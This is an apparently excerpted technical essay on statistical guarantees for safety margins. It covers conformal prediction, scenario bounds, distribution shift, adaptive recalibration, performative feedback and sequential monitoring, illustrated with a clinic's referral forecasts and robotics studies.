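A reliability level of 99% therefore needs at least 99 calibration cases, 99.9% needs 999 and 99.999% needs 99,999. With fewer cases, the method returns an infinite margin. The clinic's margin is the largest error on record if it has 99 days of data, and the second largest if it has 199. If the errors are normal, the largest of 99 errors averages about 125 places, which is nine more than the clinic would need if it knew the error distribution and far below the 497 from Cantelli's inequality.

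O'Sullivan and colleagues show that this procedure is a scenario problem in which the margin is the only decision variable and the planner discards the highest scores. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the comparison and interprets discarded scenarios as the exceptions that a conformal method already allows. The main results in the two literatures are therefore largely the same, and they require the same amount of data when there is one margin to set.

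The ranking argument cannot tailor the margin to each case. The clinic's score adds the same number of places every day, although Mondays may be harder to forecast than Thursdays. Dividing each error by that day's predicted spread before ranking would give Mondays more extra places and Thursdays fewer, with the same overall guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

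Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. For example, cases drawn in random order from a fixed pile are exchangeable, even though each draw changes what is left. Referrals that climb steadily through the year are not exchangeable. If the forecaster does not keep up with the rise, the newest day ranks highest more often than one time in n + 1, and the third step of the proof fails.

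### An average over calibration sets, or a guarantee for the set in hand

The probability in the ranking argument is an average over two random things, the next case and the calibration set. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. A clinic has only one calibration set, and the margin from that set may be more or less reliable than the average.

O'Sullivan and colleagues derive how much a margin's true violation probability can vary between calibration sets. If the cases are independent and the developer discards the r highest of n scores, this probability follows a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r. With 99 calibration days and no discards, the mean is the promised 1%. About 63% of calibration sets give the clinic a margin that achieves at least 99% reliability. The worst 5% give it a violation probability above 3%, or at least 11 short days a year.

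More data narrow the spread. With 999 days, the unluckiest 5% of sets have violation probabilities above 1.6% instead of 3%. But only about 54% of sets achieve 99% reliability, because the method adds no margin to the target, so the reliability achieved can fall above or below it.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, encounter the same limit in robotics. Their system switches from an ordinary controller to a cautious one when a learned safety estimate minus a conformal margin falls to zero. They note that for a fixed calibration set, coverage is not guaranteed to be at least 1 − α, and only concentrates around that level as the set grows.

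A calibration-conditional guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ for the particular calibration set the developer has. To obtain one, the developer sets the margin using a higher-ranked error. A clinic with 299 days of data uses its largest error and has 95% confidence of at least 99% reliability. For the same guarantee, a clinic with 999 days uses its fifth-largest error, whereas the marginal rule would use the tenth-largest. If the errors are normally distributed, the larger margin adds about 13 places.

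An authority that oversees hundreds of clinics, each with its own calibration set, might accept the marginal guarantee, since it cares about the total number of short days. The calibration-conditional guarantee is more relevant to a single clinic, which will use the same margin every day until it recalibrates. It is also more relevant to a developer deciding whether to release a system, because the developer makes that decision once, using one set of test results.

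### Losses other than a simple violation

The methods so far count violations and ignore their size. *Conformal Risk Control*, by Angelopoulos, Bates, Fisch, Lei and Schuster, extends the ranking argument to any loss that has an upper bound B and never grows when the margin grows. The developer chooses the smallest margin for which

(n × average calibration loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ allowed average loss

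Adding B allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. This gives a marginal guarantee that the expected loss on that case stays within the allowed average. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, B is 1 and the rule reduces to split conformal prediction.

Suppose the clinic may leave an average of one case a day without review, and it closes its intake once 500 cases are waiting, so B is 500. Even if its margin would have left no past case without review, it needs n + 1 to be at least 500, which means 499 days of data. With 999 days, the extra term uses up half of the allowance, so the clinic must choose a margin that would have left only about half a case a day without review in the past. If the errors are normal, that requires 97 places, compared with 83 if the clinic knew the distribution. A higher ceiling on the loss therefore requires more data or a larger margin, even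 if the loss never reaches the ceiling.

Some losses do not fall steadily as a setting becomes stricter. The clinic's AI tool might have one threshold for referring a case to staff and another for marking it urgent, and stricter thresholds could overload the reviewers and make some errors more frequent. *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates, Candès, Jordan and Lei, handles such cases with hypothesis tests. The developer lists the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds the limit, and the developer uses the data to compute a p-value, which measures how surprising the results would be if that hypothesis were true. The developer accepts only candidates whose p-values are small enough after correcting for the number of tests. The risk of every accepted setting is then within the limit, with a confidence level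 of 1 − δ.

The simplest correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 50 candidates and a δ of 5%, each has to pass at 0.1%, which raises the number of violation-free trials needed for 99% reliability from 299 to 688. With 1,000 candidates, the number rises to 986 trials. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so trying many settings is practical, provided the developer declares them beforehand.

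Dumouchelle and colleagues use the same idea to certify one of 1,000 candidate decisions on a million simulated scenarios. At 95% confidence, they subtract an allowance of 0.0022 from each success rate, so a candidate needs a simulated success rate of about 99.2% to be certified at 99%. The allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is easy to apply to any success rate but overly conservative when violations are rare. Even if a candidate never failed in the million scenarios, the inequality would bound its violation probability only at 1 in 450, while an exact binomial calculation would bound it at about 1 in 100,000.

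Calibrating a threshold does not give a system information that it lacks. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, trained a robot to pour from an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. A model that saw only camera images rated a spill unlikely in more than half of the movements that then caused one. Kim and colleagues used conformal risk calibration to make the robot more cautious in proportion to the model's errors, and it became safer but more conservative. A model with touch sensing underestimated the risk in only one movement that caused a spill. When the inputs do not reveal the danger, a developer can accept a larger margin or add a better sensor.

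### Why no guarantee covers every subgroup

A confidence level protects the clinic against an unlucky calibration set, but it doesn't ensure reliability for any particular kind of case, because both types of guarantee average over all the cases the system will meet. For example, if one day in 50 follows a public holiday, and the clinic runs short on half of those days and on no others, it runs short on 1% of all days and meets its 99% reliability level exactly. People who come in the day after a holiday still have a 50% chance of coming on a day when the clinic runs short.

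*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) states this limit for robots. The researchers measure the largest gap between the planned and actual paths in each calibration task, compute a conformal margin from those gaps, and enlarge every obstacle by that margin. The robot then completes its task with the required probability, averaged over the range of planning problems. They emphasise that this does not guarantee success at that rate on any single task, so a robot could fail often in cluttered rooms and still meet the requirement by succeeding in empty ones.

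A developer can calibrate each known group separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction, but every group then needs its own data. The clinic has about seven post-holiday days a year, so it would need 14 years to collect 99 of them for a marginal guarantee and 41 years to collect 299. No general solution exists for groups that nobody has thought to define. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that when the inputs are continuous, such as age and blood pressure, a distribution-free method with the stated coverage at every input value would have to return infinitely wide margins.

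### How much a record without violations supports

Release decisions often rest on a test in which nothing went wrong. If the true violation probability were α, the chance of n independent trials without a violation would be (1 − α)ⁿ. The developer can therefore claim a violation probability of at most α, at confidence level 1 − δ, once

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

This is the scenario bound with one decision variable. At 95% confidence, it requires roughly 3/α trials. The last column of the table shows how long the clinic would need if each day counted as one trial.

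| Violation probability | Trials with no violation | Trials with one violation | Years of daily trials, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | 820 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 8,200 |

A test set of 10,000 labelled cases with no violations supports a violation probability of at most about 1 in 3,300 per case. That corresponds to a beta of 3.4, whereas the JCSS's target for the most common design situation is 4.2, a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 over a year.

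To be likely to pass the test, a system must also be considerably better than the limit. A system that fails once in 200 cases has half the failure rate that a 99% requirement allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. At one failure in 1,000, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to pass reliably must either build a system that exceeds the requirement by this much or plan a larger test that tolerates a few failures.

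Case-by-case decisions accumulate faster. If the clinic's tool settles 1,000 routine cases a day, it reaches 300,000 in ten months. However, someone has to establish the correct answer for each case, and the cases have to be independent. A thousand images from one badly adjusted scanner may all share the same error, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand from different scanners.

Simulation can supply a million trials in seconds, as it did for Dumouchelle and colleagues. But the simulator draws its scenarios from a distribution someone chose, so a certificate based on them is only as reliable as the probabilities that distribution assigns to rare events.

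### Trusting a model of the tail

Distribution-free methods therefore cannot certify the probabilities used in structural codes from ordinary test sets. They could not do so for buildings either. Ranking alone, applied to a typical record of 49 yearly wind or snow maximums, supports only the usual characteristic load, which is exceeded in 2% of years. Engineers rely on a fitted curve to get from there to a probability of 1 in 100,000.

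Probability theory gives good reasons to assume a particular curve. Sums of many small independent effects tend towards the normal distribution, and the maximums of many values tend towards a small family of distributions that includes the Gumbel. On the Austrian data, Roald and colleagues found that a statistical test rejected the normal distribution for most of the grid limits. Margins based on it still came close to the 10% target because each line combined the errors of many sources. The violation rate was below 10% on average and below 11% in the worst case.

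Structural engineers also rarely extend one curve all the way to the failure probability. The steel rod in the earlier example fails with a probability of about 1 in 75,000. In its most likely failure, the strength is at a level that about 1 rod in 1,200 falls below, and the load is at a level that about 1 year in 370 exceeds. Both events are much closer to the range of actual measurements than the failure is, and engineers could check the strength figure directly with a few thousand tests. If the clinic assumed no curve at all and relied on Cantelli's inequality, it would need 15,800 places beyond its forecast of 1,000 cases for 99.999% reliability.

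The main objection is that data from the middle of a distribution reveal little about its far end. In the same Austrian study, the Student's t curve gave a smaller margin than the normal curve at the 10% target, and with that margin, limits were exceeded more than 15% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, the t curve requires a margin almost four times as large as the normal curve does, so its failure at 10% is no evidence that the normal curve would be safe at 1 in 100,000. Roald and colleagues also checked the margins on the same errors they had used to calculate the means and variances, which makes all of the methods look somewhat better than they are. They recommend the normal curve only where the violation probability is a guideline, and the single-peak assumption where it is a strict limit.

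If the clinic used the normal curve to set a margin for a 1 in 100,000 chance of running short, but its errors followed the t curve in the table, it would run short about once in 520 days, or 190 times as often as planned. A long record might show that the tail is heavier than normal without showing how much heavier. A t curve with five degrees of freedom gives almost the same margin at 99% as one with four (2.61 standard deviations against 2.65), but at 1 in 100,000 the margins differ by more than a third (12.0 against 16.5).

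Another objection is that a learned prediction's worst errors may have a different cause from its ordinary ones. The clinic's day-to-day errors come from many patients making separate decisions, but the 600 extra cases come from a neighbour closing, so a curve fitted to ordinary days does not account for them. Similarly, a model's small errors on familiar inputs give little indication of what it will do with an input unlike anything in its training data.

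Trusting the tail therefore seems reasonable for something like the total load on a grid, where the error is a sum of many parts and operators can check the curve at moderate levels. It is much harder to justify for a single model's judgement on individual cases. A developer who needs 1 in 100,000 there could add a second safeguard, such as human review, so that failure requires two less extreme events, as it does for the rod. If each safeguard misses one dangerous case in 316 and they fail independently, both miss about one in 100,000. About 950 violation-free trials on dangerous cases would support each figure separately at 95% confidence. Independence is doubtful, though, because the cases that confuse a model often confuse a tired reviewer too. To measure how often both fail together, the developer would again need hundreds of thousands of cases.

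## Proofs for changing data: what each guarantee assumes about the change

Suppose the clinic has correctly set its margin at 116 places for 99% reliability, and conditions then change. If the standard deviation of the forecast error rises from 50 to 75, the margin covers 1.55 standard deviations, and the clinic runs short on about 6% of days instead of 1%. If the standard deviation stays at 50 but the model starts to underpredict by 50 cases, only 66 places remain to absorb the errors, and the clinic runs short on about 9% of days. If both changes happen, the clinic runs short on 19% of days.

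*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that no method can guarantee coverage under every new distribution, because a new distribution could put the errors anywhere. Most of the guarantees below therefore assume some limit on the change. Adaptive conformal inference assumes no limit, but it guarantees coverage only as a long-run average.

### Reweighting past cases

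Sometimes the clinic knows exactly what will change. Suppose a visiting specialist, whose patients are hard to forecast, used to come one day in ten and will now come three days in ten. Specialist days become three times as common, and other days 0.78 times as common (70% of days instead of 90%). The numbers 3 and 0.78 are likelihood ratios, the probability of a type of case in the new data divided by its probability in the old.

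Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use such ratios to adapt conformal prediction. Each calibration day i gets the share

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(Xₙ₊₁))

where X stands for what the clinic knows about a day in advance, w is the likelihood ratio and day n + 1 is the new day. Split conformal prediction gives every day the same share. The weighted method instead picks the smallest margin for which the past days with errors within it have shares adding up to at least 1 − α. The new day's own share counts as an infinitely large error, because its outcome is still unknown. On a specialist day that share is about 3/(n + 3), and it must not exceed 1%, so the clinic needs about 297 past days for a finite margin, three times the usual 99.

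Reweighting also makes the result noisier, because the margin depends more heavily on fewer days. Tibshirani and colleagues quote a rule of thumb for the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If the clinic has 1,000 past days, 100 of them with the specialist, the 1,000 weighted days are about as informative as 692 unweighted ones.

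The researchers tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils, with a coverage target of 90%. They split the data at random 5,000 times, and each time drew a second test set that favoured measurements with low frequencies and a thick layer of slowed air along the airfoil. The unweighted method covered 90.2% of ordinary test cases but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. With the true weights, the method covered 90.8% of the shifted cases, although coverage varied more from split to split.

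The researchers knew the true weights because they had created the shift themselves. In practice, developers usually have to estimate the weights from a large set of new inputs, which is difficult when each input has many features. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes a method that avoids estimating the weights directly, and reports better results than existing methods on high-dimensional data.

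The method also needs overlap, meaning that every type of case in the new data must have had some chance of appearing in the old. If the clinic starts opening on Sundays, it has no past Sunday cases to reweight.

The most important assumption, which statisticians call covariate shift, is that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same even if the inputs change. Suppose the supplier updates the AI tool so that it refers 50 more of the same cases each day. The inputs do not change, so every weight stays at 1, the margin stays at 116, and the clinic runs short on 9% of days. Estimating the weights accurately would not reveal the problem.

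Angelopoulos and colleagues use similar weights for label shift, in which outcomes become more or less common but each outcome still comes with the same kind of inputs, as when a disease spreads without changing its symptoms. The developer then needs the likelihood ratio of the outcomes, but the outcomes of new cases are unknown. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026) warns that errors in guessed outcomes carry over into the ratio, and that a parameter sensitive to the tail can amplify them. High reliability levels depend on the tail, so they are the most exposed to these errors.

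### Limits on how far the distribution moves

A developer who cannot describe the change may still be willing to limit its size. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. One such event is that the error exceeds the margin. If the distance is at most ρ (rho), then

new violation probability ≤ α + ρ

To keep the original target, the developer must calibrate at α − ρ. With a target of 1% and a ρ of 0.5%, the clinic calibrates at 0.5%. This requires a margin of 129 places if the errors are normal, or at least 199 days of data if the clinic sets the margin by ranking the errors. Once ρ reaches 1%, the clinic would have to calibrate at 0%, which requires an infinite margin.

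In the clinic's examples, the distance far exceeds that limit. It is about 19% when the standard deviation rises to 75, and 38% when the model underpredicts by 50. The bound therefore allows violation probabilities of up to 20% and 39%, although the true ones are 6% and 9%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* reports that estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the two densities, so developers also cannot easily check such a bound.

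*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) applies the same idea to gradual drift. The developer fixes a weight for each past day in advance, for example giving recent days more weight. Each past day also has a distance, which measures how much the distribution of the errors would change if that day and the new one swapped places. Coverage falls by at most the weighted average of these distances. Suppose the distance grows by 0.02 percentage points for each day of age. Even if the clinic uses only the latest 99 days, the fewest that allow a 99% margin, the average distance is about one percentage point, and the bound on violations doubles to 2%. With normally distributed errors, a model whose predictions fall behind by one more referral every eight weeks would drift this much, but the true violation probability would rise only to about 1.05%.

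*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens such bounds by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative curves. For the clinic's rise in spread, this lowers the amount added to α from 19% to 9.7%, which is still too large to protect a 1% target.

Likelihood ratios give a different kind of limit. If no event can become more than w times as probable as before, then

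new violation probability ≤ w × α

and calibrating at α/w is enough to keep the target. In the specialist example w is 3. The clinic would calibrate at 0.33%, which takes 136 places with normal errors and at least 299 days of data with ranked ones. It does not have to know which days are specialist days. The table compares the two bounds for this change, which has a total variation distance of 20%.

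| Violation probability before the change | Upper bound from total variation (ρ = 20%) | Upper bound from the likelihood ratio (w = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 21% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20.001% | 0.003% |

Both bounds describe the same change, and they agree for a 1-in-10 target. They differ at small probabilities because a total variation bound limits only how many cases move, and all of those cases could land beyond the margin. Under the ratio bound, a rare event can become at most three times as common. If every shortage used to fall on a specialist day, the violation rate would rise from 1% to exactly 3%.

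However, many ordinary changes have no finite w. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) distinguishes a known ratio, which is enough for weighted conformal prediction to be valid, from a bounded ratio, a stronger assumption that its own examples with normal distributions do not meet. The clinic's drifts do not meet it either. When the model underpredicts by 50, an error of 116 becomes about six times as likely as before and an error of 300 about 245 times as likely, and the ratio keeps growing with the size of the error. To stay at 1%, the clinic would have had to calibrate as if w were 23, and for a target of 1 in 100,000, as if it were about 140. When the standard deviation rises to 75, these figures are 41 and more than 100,000.

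A ratio bound is therefore most convincing when the change is a new mix of groups already in the calibration data. It gives little protection when the errors themselves grow.

### Constraints that hold for a whole set of distributions

A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the limit to hold with probability at least 1 − α under every distribution in a chosen set, called the ambiguity set. The clinic's Cantelli margin of 497 places already meets this requirement for the set of all error distributions with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50. If the set also allows the mean error to rise to 50 and the standard deviation to 75, the margin becomes 50 + 9.95 × 75, or about 796 places. If the clinic allowed the same changes but assumed that errors stay normally distributed, it would need a margin of 225 places.

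Other ambiguity sets contain all distributions within some distance, or radius, of the calibration data. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, describe one by Aolaritei and colleagues that uses two limits. A share ρ of the cases may move anywhere, and every other error may move by at most ε (epsilon). Apart from a small correction for sample size, the margin is

margin = (value that a share 1 − α + ρ of past errors stay below) + ε

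If the clinic sets ε at 50 and ρ at zero, it needs 166 places, which is exactly enough when the model underpredicts. The same ε would raise the margin for a risk of 1 in 100,000 from 213 to 263 places. Limiting how far each error can move can therefore give a guarantee at very small probabilities, which limiting the share of moved cases cannot. Covering the rise in spread takes both limits, because the largest errors move the furthest. With an ε of 70 and a ρ of about 0.5%, the clinic would provide 199 places, although 174 would be enough.

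All of this depends on the radius, which the calibration data do not supply. Rahaman and colleagues state that no one can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge, and that a developer could treat it as a "tuning knob". Choosing the radius then amounts to choosing the reliability level. If a developer picks the radius after seeing which margins leave the product useful, the proof remains valid but gives users little reason for confidence. A record of past shifts would be a better basis. For example, the clinic could check how much its 99% error value has changed from year to year and set ε above the largest change. Someone other than the developer could also set the radius before the tests, much as a code committee sets the safety factors for every engineer.

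Rahaman and colleagues try to estimate the shift while the system is running. In their simulation, a car drives along a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, one coming towards it in its own lane. They created ten shifted environments by making the other agents slightly faster and moving their destinations sideways in steps. They then trained a diffusion model, a type of generative model, on data from five of these environments to produce synthetic prediction errors for a given average sideways speed. While driving, the car briefly measures that speed, generates matching errors, and uses them to set its margin. The diffusion model was not trained on the other five environments, though four of them lay between environments in the training data.

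The study compared four margins, each with a 90% reliability target. One came from the original data and one from the synthetic errors alone. The other two added an allowance for the difference between synthetic and real errors, which the researchers either estimated from test data or calculated from a mathematical bound. When the car planned its whole route once at the start, the margin from the original data led to frequent safety violations, and the margin from synthetic errors alone sometimes failed. Both margins with the allowance kept the car almost perfectly safe and reached the 90% target in all ten environments. When the car replanned at every step, collisions became less common even where coverage had fallen, so feedback made up for part of the error in the margin.

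Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step without the synthetic errors, and less than half a second with the 500 to 1,000 samples needed for the 90% target. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, although one time step in their simulation lasts only 125 milliseconds. The setting also favours the method, because one measurable quantity describes the whole shift. A language model's users can change in many ways that no such quantity captures. The researchers leave for future work environments that shift repeatedly and other agents that react to the car.

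### Correcting the margin after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the change and instead adjust the margin as outcomes arrive. On day t the clinic uses the margin that a share 1 − αₜ of past errors stay below. Afterwards it updates αₜ by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the clinic ran short and 0 if it did not, and γ (gamma) is a step size. A short day lowers αₜ and so widens the next margin, and every other day narrows it slightly. For any data whatsoever, the share of short days over the first T days satisfies

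|share of short days − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

The proof sums the updates to αₜ. Their total equals γ times the difference between the allowed and actual numbers of short days, and αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

Suppose the clinic starts at its target of 1% and uses a step of 0.01. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the bound is (0.99 + 0.01) / (10,000 × 0.01) = 0.01. This is one percentage point, as large as the target, so the guarantee ensures only that the clinic ran short on at most 2% of days. Gibbs and Candès use a step of 0.005 in their experiments, which would give a bound of about two points over the same period. They also argue that the bound is close to the best possible just after the start, unless one assumes a good starting value.

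The guarantee also relies on infinite margins. With a step of 0.01, one short day lowers αₜ from 1% to 0.01%. If the next day is also short, αₜ becomes negative, and for about 98 days the method returns an infinite margin, under which no violation can occur. A clinic cannot open infinitely many places, but it could stop using the AI tool for that time. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the method to analyse robot safety, states the guarantee only for an unclipped αₜ and a margin that may become infinite. If a developer caps the margin at a practical size, the proof no longer applies.

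The guarantee covers an average, so it allows failures to cluster. If the clinic went 1,000 days without a shortage, αₜ would rise to about 11%, and the margin would shrink to about 61 places if past errors are normally distributed. A sudden surge in referrals could then leave the clinic short on twelve days in a row before the margin became infinite. Even so, the clinic would have run short on about 1.2% of days over the whole period, close to its target.

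In practice, the method can do much better than its bound. Gibbs and Candès applied it to the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a coverage target of 90%. They show four stocks for which a fixed margin clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive margin, coverage over each two-year window stayed within the variation expected from chance, and the method performed well for all 12 stocks. However, those tests allowed one violation in ten, so the method received frequent feedback. With a target of one violation in 100,000, it would almost never have a violation to learn from.

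Gibbs and Candès also proved a result about shorter periods, but it assumes that the size of the shift is known, the data follow a particular type of hidden process, and nobody refits the model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) acknowledges that none of these assumptions can reasonably be expected to hold in practice. Its method needs none of them and also adapts when the speed of the shift changes.

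Each decision's outcome must be known soon enough to update the margin before many more decisions rely on it. The clinic knows by evening whether it ran short. If the limit concerned missed diagnoses, the outcome might take years to appear, and some violations would never be detected. The update counts an undetected violation as a success, so it would reduce the margin when a larger one was needed.

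### When the decision changes the data

So far the referrals have changed for reasons unrelated to the clinic's decisions. But suppose the clinic publishes its forecast, and doctors refer more patients when they see that it expects to be busy and has opened more places. The forecast then affects the number it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that its previous version has influenced. A model is a stable point if retraining it on data it has influenced leaves it unchanged.

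*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the usual condition under which retraining converges to a single stable point:

ε < c / s

Here ε is the sensitivity, a limit on how far the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. The constant c is the minimum curvature of the loss function the model is trained to minimise, and s limits how fast the slope of that function can change. If the clinic's model predicts the average and minimises half the squared error, c and s are both 1, so the condition requires that each extra case in the forecast attract less than one extra referral.

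Suppose doctors refer 500 cases plus half the number in the published forecast. A forecast of 1,100 then brings 1,050 referrals, the retrained forecast of 1,050 brings 1,025, and repeated retraining settles at 1,000. If each extra case in the forecast brought 1.2 extra referrals, every retraining would move the forecast further from the level at which it matches the referrals. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the condition for settling is easier to meet when only part of the data reacts to the forecast. If half the referrals come from doctors who never see the forecast, the other half can be twice as sensitive to it and still meet the condition.

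The condition requires that small changes in the model produce only small changes in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this condition often fails when people act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. For instance, doctors might send 1,100 cases when the forecast is below 1,000 and 900 when it is above. With repeated retraining, the forecast would then alternate between 1,100 and 900 forever.

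A stable point can still be a bad model. *Performative Prediction* proves that, under certain conditions on the loss, every stable point is close to the best possible model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable point has the highest possible loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. If retraining no longer changes the model, a developer can conclude that the feedback has settled, which makes new calibration data more useful, but can't conclude that the system is safe.

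Cherenson and Panagou (2026) point out in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* that a safety margin can cause the same feedback in teams of robots. A larger margin changes how the robots move, which changes the errors the margin was calculated from. In the clinic, suppose doctors respond to the number of places rather than the forecast, and send one more case for every two places added. The clinic originally offered exactly 1,000 places, and adds 116 based on its record of errors. Doctors then send 58 more cases, so only 58 of the added places are left to absorb errors, and the clinic runs short on 12% of days. Recalibrating on the new record gives a margin of 174, but the clinic still runs short on 4% of days. The margin approaches the correct value of 232 only after several rounds of recalibration.

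Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, calculate the reaction in advance. Let r be the present margin, q the margin that the latest data call for, and κ (kappa) a limit on how far others' behaviour moves for each unit of change in the margin. The next margin must be at least q plus κ times the size of the change from r. If κ is below 1, the smallest margin that satisfies this is

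(q − κr) / (1 − κ) if the margin must grow, or (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if it can shrink

For the clinic, κ is 0.5, r is zero and q is 116, so the first formula gives 232 places in one step. The paper proves that each new margin is safe at the required reliability and confidence levels, provided a safe plan exists for it. It also proves that the margins converge if κ is below one third.

They tested the method at a 90% reliability level in two simulations. In the first, a car passes a pedestrian who moves away from it, while the car's prediction model deliberately ignores this reaction. They ran 1,000 trials after each change of plan. Their margin started large and settled at about 0.78 in the simulation's units of distance, with coverage at or above the target throughout. A method that recalibrated each time without allowing for the reaction had coverage close to zero in the early rounds and recovered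 only once its margin settled. Margins of about 0.54, based on a single early calibration, lost nearly all coverage and did not recover.

In the second simulation, a small drone flew among five others. The margin fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre within five rounds, and coverage stayed above 90%. But every method, including the naive ones, avoided all collisions because the other drones had learned to keep their distance, so the simulation is weak evidence of which method is safer. It also used a κ of 0.6, above the convergence proof's limit of one third, so the proof does not explain why the margin settled.

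Cherenson and Panagou extend the approach to teams with several types of robot, such as ground vehicles and aircraft. They calculate one score per mission for each type of robot, so the errors of robots within a mission can depend on each other. They also add a bound on how much each score can rise when the margins change. As in the car study, the guarantee depends on this bound being correct. An engineer can derive the bound from a robot's equations of motion if its controller is known. For pedestrians, patients or people trying to misuse a system, the bound would have to come from observed behaviour, and people can react abruptly or change how they react.

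Data can also shift when nobody reacts, because an optimiser tends to choose the options on which its model is wrong. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) addresses this problem by calibrating on the chosen decisions.

### How long a broken margin goes unnoticed

If a developer cannot limit the change in advance, the remaining option is to detect it. A sequential test lets the clinic check its record every day without raising the probability of a false alarm with each check. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether its rate of short days has risen from 1% to 6%. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 6 on each short day, since such a day is six times as likely under the higher rate. On any other day it multiplies the score by 0.94/0.99, or about 0.95. If the true rate is still 1%, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

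If the true rate has risen to 6%, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.059 a day on average. The score then takes between 51 and 81 days on average to reach the threshold of 20, depending on how far past it the last short day pushes the score. The table repeats the calculation for rarer violations, always with a true rate six times the promised one.

| Promised violation probability | Average trials until the alarm | Average violations by then | Time with one trial a day |
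|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 51–81 | 3–5 | 2–3 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 520–830 | 3–5 | 1.4–2.3 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 52,000–83,000 | 3–5 | 140–230 years |

The number of violations needed for an alarm hardly depends on the promised level. A system that handles 1,000 cases a day could collect 83,000 trials in under three months, provided someone checks every outcome. But if a single violation could kill people, a test that needs three to five violations to raise an alarm is of little use as a safeguard.

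These times also assume that the score is 1 when the change happens. After a good year, the score would have fallen to about 1/200,000 and would need another seven months to return to 1. A monitor for continuous use therefore resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The resets remove the 5% limit on false alarms, so the threshold has to rise. A threshold of 1,000 ensures an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms, and the clinic would then detect the higher rate within about five months on average.

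The clinic can react much sooner if it tests the size of every forecast error instead of counting short days, because almost every day then provides some evidence. With normally distributed errors and the original threshold of 20, a test designed for the purpose would detect an underprediction of 50 cases in about a week, and the rise in standard deviation to 75 in two to three weeks. The alarm may sound before the clinic has run short. This works only if the change shows up in ordinary errors. If a neighbouring clinic closes without warning and sends 600 extra cases in one day, the earlier errors contain no sign of it.

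## Simulation benchmarks: margins at decisions chosen by an optimiser

A margin can fail even when the data stay the same, because an optimiser tends to choose options that forecast errors make look better than they are. Suppose the clinic sends its cases to whichever of ten review centres has the lowest forecast load, and has that centre open 116 places more than the forecast, which would be enough on 99% of days for a centre chosen in advance. If the ten centres turn out equally busy, the one with the lowest forecast is the one whose load the model has underestimated most. The clinic then runs short whenever the largest of the ten errors exceeds 116. If the errors are independent, this happens on 9.6% of days, the same share as for the ten independent departments. With a hundred centres, it would happen on 63% of days.

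For a short list of options, a larger margin can restore 99% reliability. As with the departments, this takes 155 extra places for ten centres and 186 for a hundred. But an engineer who sets a temperature or a pipe diameter chooses from a continuous range, so the margin can't be based on the number of options.

Such choices often involve constraint learning, in which a developer fits a model to data about a limit that has no known formula, and the optimiser uses the model in place of the limit. Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026), in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, give the example of radiotherapy, where damage to healthy tissue depends on biological factors that differ between patients. They point out that developers usually train the model to be accurate everywhere, although only its accuracy near the final decision matters.

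The true limit on a decision x is h(x) ≤ 0, and the learned limit is ĥ(x) ≤ 0. Where h is larger than ĥ, the learned limit is too lenient and permits some decisions that the true limit forbids. These often have a lower objective value than any decision the true limit allows, so an optimiser that minimises the objective under the learned limit tends to choose a decision in this region.
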